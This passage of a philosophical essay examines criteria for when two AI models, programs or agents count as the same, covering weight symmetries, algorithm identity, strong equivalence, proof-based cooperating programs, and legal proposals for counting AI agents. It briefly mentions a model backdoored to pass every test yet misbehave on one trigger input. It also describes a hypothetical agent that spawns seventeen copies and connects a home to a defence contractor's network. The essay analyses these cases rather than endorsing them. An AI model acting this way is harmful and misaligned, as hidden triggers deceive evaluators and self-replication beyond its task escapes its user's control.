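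In his view, structure fails as a criterion of sameness because many sets of weights give the same outputs, so picking one of them as the model is arbitrary. Only the architecture is easy to compare, because developers write it down.

Companies can also track the training process by keeping records of the data, code and tests. Glukhov accepts that this is useful but says it only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide when two training runs count as producing the same system. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models still failed on different prompts, which supports Glukhov's point.

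### Whether a fact exists and whether anyone can check it

Glukhov's conclusion about behaviour doesn't follow from his argument. Suppose two networks have fixed weights, run on identical chips and always choose the most likely token. Either they give the same output on every possible prompt, or they differ on at least one. If they differ, they do so even if nobody ever finds that prompt.

Glukhov himself worries that someone could modify a model so that it passes every test but does something harmful in response to one particular input. This is dangerous only because the modified model differs from the original even while nobody knows about that input.

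The contrast with ordinary software is also weaker than he suggests. The loop and formula programs have too many inputs to try one by one, and Rice's theorem is about ordinary programs. A specification defines what a program should do, but somebody still has to check that the program does it. After training, a network is a fixed program too, and some networks, such as those that learned modular addition, are small enough to test completely.

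His argument does show that no practical number of tests can prove that a new model behaves exactly like the old one. A criterion that requires such proof is of little use to a regulator, because nobody can apply it. But this would change if someone found an efficient way to prove facts about large networks, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

### Grouping the symmetric copies

The objection about weights has a simpler answer. We can group all the symmetric copies of a network and count the group as one structure, just as we treat 1/2, 2/4 and 50/100 as three ways of writing one number.

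Glukhov asks anyone who relies on structure to supply a rule that picks a representative from each group, as reducing to lowest terms does for equal fractions. Such a rule is convenient but not necessary. We can check that 6/8 equals 9/12 without reducing either fraction, because 6 × 12 and 8 × 9 are both 72. An evaluator can likewise search directly for a swap or a rotation that turns one network into the other.

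The evaluator does have to decide which changes to ignore, and this depends on what will happen to the network. Here again is the small ReLU network from earlier, with a copy whose first unit has been rescaled by 10:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+4), \qquad 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+4).$$

Both networks output 19 at x = 2, and they agree on every other input. Suppose a developer compresses them by rounding every weight to the nearest whole number. The original doesn't change, but the 0.3 in the rescaled copy becomes 0, so its first unit has no effect and its output at x = 2 falls to 10. Rescaling is therefore harmless if people run the network as it is, but not if they round its weights this way.

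Glukhov's practical advice survives these objections. He wants anyone who claims that two models are the same to say which relation they mean. A claim about behaviour should include the range of inputs and the tolerance, a claim about structure should include the transformations to ignore, and a claim about process should include what makes two training runs count as the same. He also wants people to treat similar benchmark scores as evidence that two models are both adequate for a task, not that they are the same model.

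Once we choose a criterion, whether two policies or reward functions are the same is a matter of fact, not opinion. Similarly, the population of London depends on which of several reasonable boundaries we use for the city, but a census can still get the number wrong for any one of them.

### "The same algorithm"

The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would say exactly when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no equivalence relation on programs can do this. They consider only programs that run one step at a time, with no randomness and no outside input while running. If a definition fails for these programs, it also fails for any class that includes them.

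Two people can reasonably disagree about sameness, as the example of Euclid's method shows, and one person can give different answers for different purposes. For example, suppose program Q turns one long text into another, and program P then processes the result. We could run Q, store its whole output and pass it to P. Or we could start P and, whenever it needs a character of Q's output, run Q from the beginning and keep only that character.

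Suppose Q's output has a million characters, each run of Q takes a million steps, and P reads each character once. The first method runs Q once but has to store a million characters. The second stores hardly anything but spends about a trillion steps running Q. A programmer with a small device or a strict deadline has to treat these as different algorithms, though one with plenty of memory and time might reasonably call the difference an implementation detail.

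#### Sorting exam papers

A third example is how Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically. With 64 papers, he would make 16 stacks of four and sort each stack by insertion, taking one paper at a time and putting it in its place among those already sorted. He would then merge the stacks in pairs until there was only one.

Starting with stacks of eight instead of four hardly seems to make this a new algorithm, nor does going from eight to 16. But if he keeps doubling the stack size, he ends up with one stack of 64 and sorts everything by insertion. If he keeps halving it, he ends up with 64 stacks of one and sorts everything by merging. Computer scientists regard insertion sort and mergesort as quite different algorithms. In the worst case, insertion needs 2,016 comparisons for 64 papers and merging needs 321.

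So someone could judge each pair of neighbours in this series to be the same but the two ends to be different. An equivalence relation doesn't allow that, for the same reason it doesn't allow a tolerance on test scores. Blass and colleagues conclude that the everyday notion of "the same algorithm" may not be an equivalence relation, even for one person with one purpose.

#### Better and worse relations

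It doesn't follow that all relations are equally good. Blass and colleagues themselves call one of them "natural and important". It counts two programs as the same if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same next step from every state. (They call this behavioural equivalence, but it is much stricter than behavioural identity, because it compares every step and not only the outputs.)

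This relation doesn't match everyday usage, since renaming a variable breaks it, but two programs that satisfy it take the same number of steps on every input. Being last saved on the same day of the week is also a precise equivalence relation between programs, but we can infer almost nothing else about two programs from the fact that they satisfy it.

Once people have chosen a purpose, their agreement doesn't determine which criteria of sameness serve it. For example, if a company wants to know how long a program will take, it shouldn't treat two programs as the same just because they give the same outputs for the same inputs, since one may run more slowly. This criterion would be wrong for the company's purpose even if the whole industry agreed to use it.

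### Strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists have a more ambitious idea of sameness, because they want to know how people think. A computer model that gives the same answers as a person, including the same mistakes, is weakly equivalent to that person. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a good explanation needs strong equivalence, in which the model uses the same algorithm as the person, built from the same basic operations, though the hardware can be different.

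Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they always give the same output and we can pair their intermediate states one to one, so that whenever one procedure goes from state S to state T, the other goes from the partner of S to the partner of T. For n = 4, the loop program's total goes through 0, 1, 3 and 6 before reaching 10, while the formula program goes through 20. We can't pair these states one to one, so the programs are only weakly equivalent.

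Buller uses the distinction against the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who imagines a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. We guess that it calculates

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n,$$

and further tests agree. Then the programmer tells us that the last step actually adds 2n and subtracts n. Flanagan would accept both accounts as explanations, because they always predict the same output. Buller replies that they describe different sequences of states, and the computer goes through only one of them. I​f we are asking how this computer works, at most one of the accounts is true.

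Buller's argument is convincing, but his definition counts some different procedures as the same. For example, we can calculate 2n + 2 by doubling n and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. For n = 3, the first goes from 3 to 6 to 8, and the second goes from 3 to 4 to 8. Pairing the intermediate values 2n and n + 1 satisfies the definition for every n, although the two procedures do different things in a different order. To separate them, we also have to require that paired steps use the same basic operation.

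Pylyshyn's requirement about basic operations does this, and it may also solve the problem with Euclid's method. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, a system's functional architecture supplies the basic operations from which its algorithms are made. Whether the two versions of Euclid's method differ would then depend on whether the machine has division built in. If the human brain has a fixed set of basic operations, researchers studying people have to discover the level of description rather than choose it.

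Pylyshyn proposed a test for which mental operations are built in. As idiolect's *cognitive penetrability criterion* (2006) summarises it, if beliefs or extra information affect how someone performs, the performance doesn't come from the built-in, or primitive, operations. Suppose people take longer to imagine travelling across a large map than a small one. If the difference disappears when someone tells them the journey is instantaneous, it came from their beliefs about journeys, not from a built-in scanning operation.

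#### Evidence from response times

Two procedures that always give the same answers may take different amounts of time. Pylyshyn therefore suggested ranking problems both by how long people take to solve them and by how many steps a model needs, then checking whether the rankings match.

Buller describes a well-known experiment of this kind, which Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw another digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They might search their memory of the list and stop at a match, or they might always check the whole list before answering. The answers would be the same, but the number of comparisons would not:

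| Digit shown after a list of six | Stopping at a match | Checking the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 1 | 6 |
| Last on the list | 6 | 6 |
| Not on the list | 6 | 6 |

People took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. That suggests they checked the whole list every time, even though stopping at a match would be more efficient. Buller concludes that we can't assume the brain uses the simplest or most efficient procedure.

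Response times can rule out some procedures, but they rarely leave only one. Suppose people in Sternberg's experiment compare the new digit with the whole list at once but share a limited amount of attention among the comparisons. If one comparison takes 40 milliseconds with full attention, six comparisons with a sixth of the attention each would take 240 milliseconds. Six full-speed comparisons in a row would also take 240 milliseconds, and position on the list makes no difference in either case. *Cognitive Architectures*, a textbook chapter, notes that psychologists can infer different processes from Sternberg's results.

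Pylyshyn (1979) made a similar point against researchers who thought response times proved that people turn mental images through every position in between. He replied that it was easy to think of a different kind of model that would produce the same times.

Buller has a more basic objection. A model specifies how many steps a procedure has, but not how long each one takes in the brain. If different brain processes can carry out the same kind of step on different occasions, ten steps might take longer than fourteen. He argues that response times can help us choose between models only if each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state. This condition may be stricter than researchers need. If one kind of step takes about the same time on average, however the brain carries it out, researchers could still use many trials to distinguish one comparison from six.

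The other kinds of evidence Pylyshyn mentions have problems too. Error rates can't tell two models apart if both already reproduce people's mistakes. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, but people are often wrong about what influenced their answers, and the basic steps are probably too small to notice.

#### Strong equivalence for trained networks

Researchers can record every intermediate state of a neural network, so they don't have to infer its steps from response times. But knowing the basic operations helps much less than it might with people. At the lowest level, a network adds, multiplies and applies a few fixed functions. Two networks with the same architecture do this in the same order and differ only in the numbers they use.

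By that standard, all networks with one architecture run the same algorithm, whether they add numbers or translate French. Researchers who want to know whether two networks add in the same way need a description at a level between single multiplications and the complete table of inputs and outputs. The hardware doesn't determine that level, so the congruity test leaves the choice to the evaluator. A particular network may have a best level, such as the one that best predicts the effects of damage, but researchers have to show this case by case.

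### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a problem in which a program itself has to judge whether another program is enough like it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

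Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way each get 1 point when they could have had 2. Now suppose the players are programs that play only once and can read each other's source code before choosing.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss a simple program for this game, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

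But CliqueBot's criterion requires the source code to match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A program could instead try to judge its opponent by behaviour, by running the opponent's code. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. There is also no general method for checking whether two programs agree on every input.

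#### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues describe another program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do. Each seems to wait for the other to commit first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □A mean that there is a proof of A. The programs' code guarantees that

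$$\Box B \rightarrow A \quad \text{and} \quad \Box A \rightarrow B.$$

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B).$$

The proof system can establish this line just by examining the code. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. Here P is "A and B", so there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds its half of the proof and cooperates.

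This argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so it still works if one copy contains an extra comment or is written in a different programming language. Barasz and colleagues' version allows proofs of any length, which no real program could search through. Critch proves that programs with a large enough limit on proof length also cooperate. He reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about two such programs, and all of them got the answer wrong at first.

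FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and gain a point. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
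| Copy with an extra comment | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Program that always defects | defects | defects | defects |

FairBot does better than CliqueBot because it checks whether its opponent will cooperate with it, the one fact that affects its payoff, rather than whether its opponent is the same program. The programs it cooperates with don't form an equivalence class. FairBot cooperates mutually with both PrudentBot and the program that always cooperates, but PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates.

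An evaluator can sometimes do the same. If all that matters is whether a new model will leak customers' passwords, the evaluator can test for that without deciding whether it is the same model as before.

FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof, even if the opponent would have cooperated. That would happen often with large neural networks, because it is hard to prove facts about their weights. Researchers still use the idea, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation for policies that receive each other's code.

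### Sameness by function and trustworthiness

Two recent proposals start from a purpose and work out a criterion from it. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wants to say when an AI system remains the same system after retraining. Many philosophers think that manufactured things have no well-defined conditions for remaining the same. Ferrario thinks AI systems do, and counts two of them as the same at a given time if they meet three conditions:

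1. They have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data.
2. They have the same trustworthiness profile, which is a set of explicit commitments such as "keep accuracy above 90%".
3. They are at the same level of trustworthiness, according to some agreed measure.

If accuracy is the only commitment, the level might be 1 for accuracy of at least 90%, 0.5 for accuracy from 70% up to 90%, and 0 below that. Using levels instead of a rule like "within two points" keeps the relation an equivalence relation.

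For Ferrario, two systems can count as the same even if their weights and architecture are completely different. He imagines two parcel-sorting machines that use different networks but have the same commitments and the same level, and counts them as identical as sorting machines. He also imagines two hospitals that buy copies of one program for finding fractures. One retrains its copy carefully and the other doesn't. When the second copy becomes less reliable, the two are no longer the same system, even though they have the same name and came from the same company.

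This criterion suits a buyer who wants to replace one system with another, but it can miss differences that matter. If the level is the average of an accuracy score and a safety score, a system with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.7 for safety has the same level as one with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for safety. If both also meet their commitments, they count as identical, even though a hospital might have good reason to accept only one.

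The criterion is also unclear about repairs. In another of Ferrario's examples, a fault makes a fitness app less trustworthy, and engineers restore its original level by replacing the model. He says the repaired app is a different app from the original. But his formula for sameness over time only compares the function, profile and level at two moments. All three match before the fault and after the repair, so under the formula they are the same app. To get the result he wants, he has to require that the level never drops in between.

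### Telling AI agents apart for liability

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) need a criterion for a different purpose, to decide whom to hold responsible when AI agents cause harm. They imagine a person who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and at some point one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network. The law can't respond sensibly without knowing how many agents there were and which of them made the connection.

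They distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity separates AI agents from each other, so that a penalty can influence the agent that caused the harm. They think the law will need both, because people can't supervise every decision their agents make.

An example with human twins shows what thick identity has to track. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to what Betty did while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

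Arbel and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between agents should follow their goals. Comparing weights isn't enough to draw these boundaries, because two copies of a model can have conflicting instructions, and two different models can work towards the same goal.

This criterion is hard to apply by examining the agents, since many goals can explain the same behaviour. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal entity, the A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold money, make contracts and face lawsuits, and it acts only through a digital certificate that its managers control. An agent that shares control with others who have different goals risks losing the resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues expect this risk to make agents choose their partners carefully, and they expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, until each surviving A-corp pursues a fairly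 consistent set of goals.

This would spare courts from inferring agents' goals from their weights. But it assumes that AI agents can judge each other's goals well enough to choose partners, when human researchers often can't. It also assumes that agents will care about their A-corp's losses. An agent that needs only a few minutes to achieve its aim may have no reason to care if its A-corp is bankrupt a month later.

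The two proposals can lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. Two rival warehouses might use parcel-sorting agents with the same function, commitments and trustworthiness level. Ferrario would count them as the same system, but a court should treat them as two agents, because fining one warehouse's A-corp gives the other's no reason to change. Conversely, an agent that negotiates contracts and one that keeps accounts could belong to a single A-corp. They would share liability, but a buyer would learn nothing about the accounting agent from a safety test of the negotiating agent.
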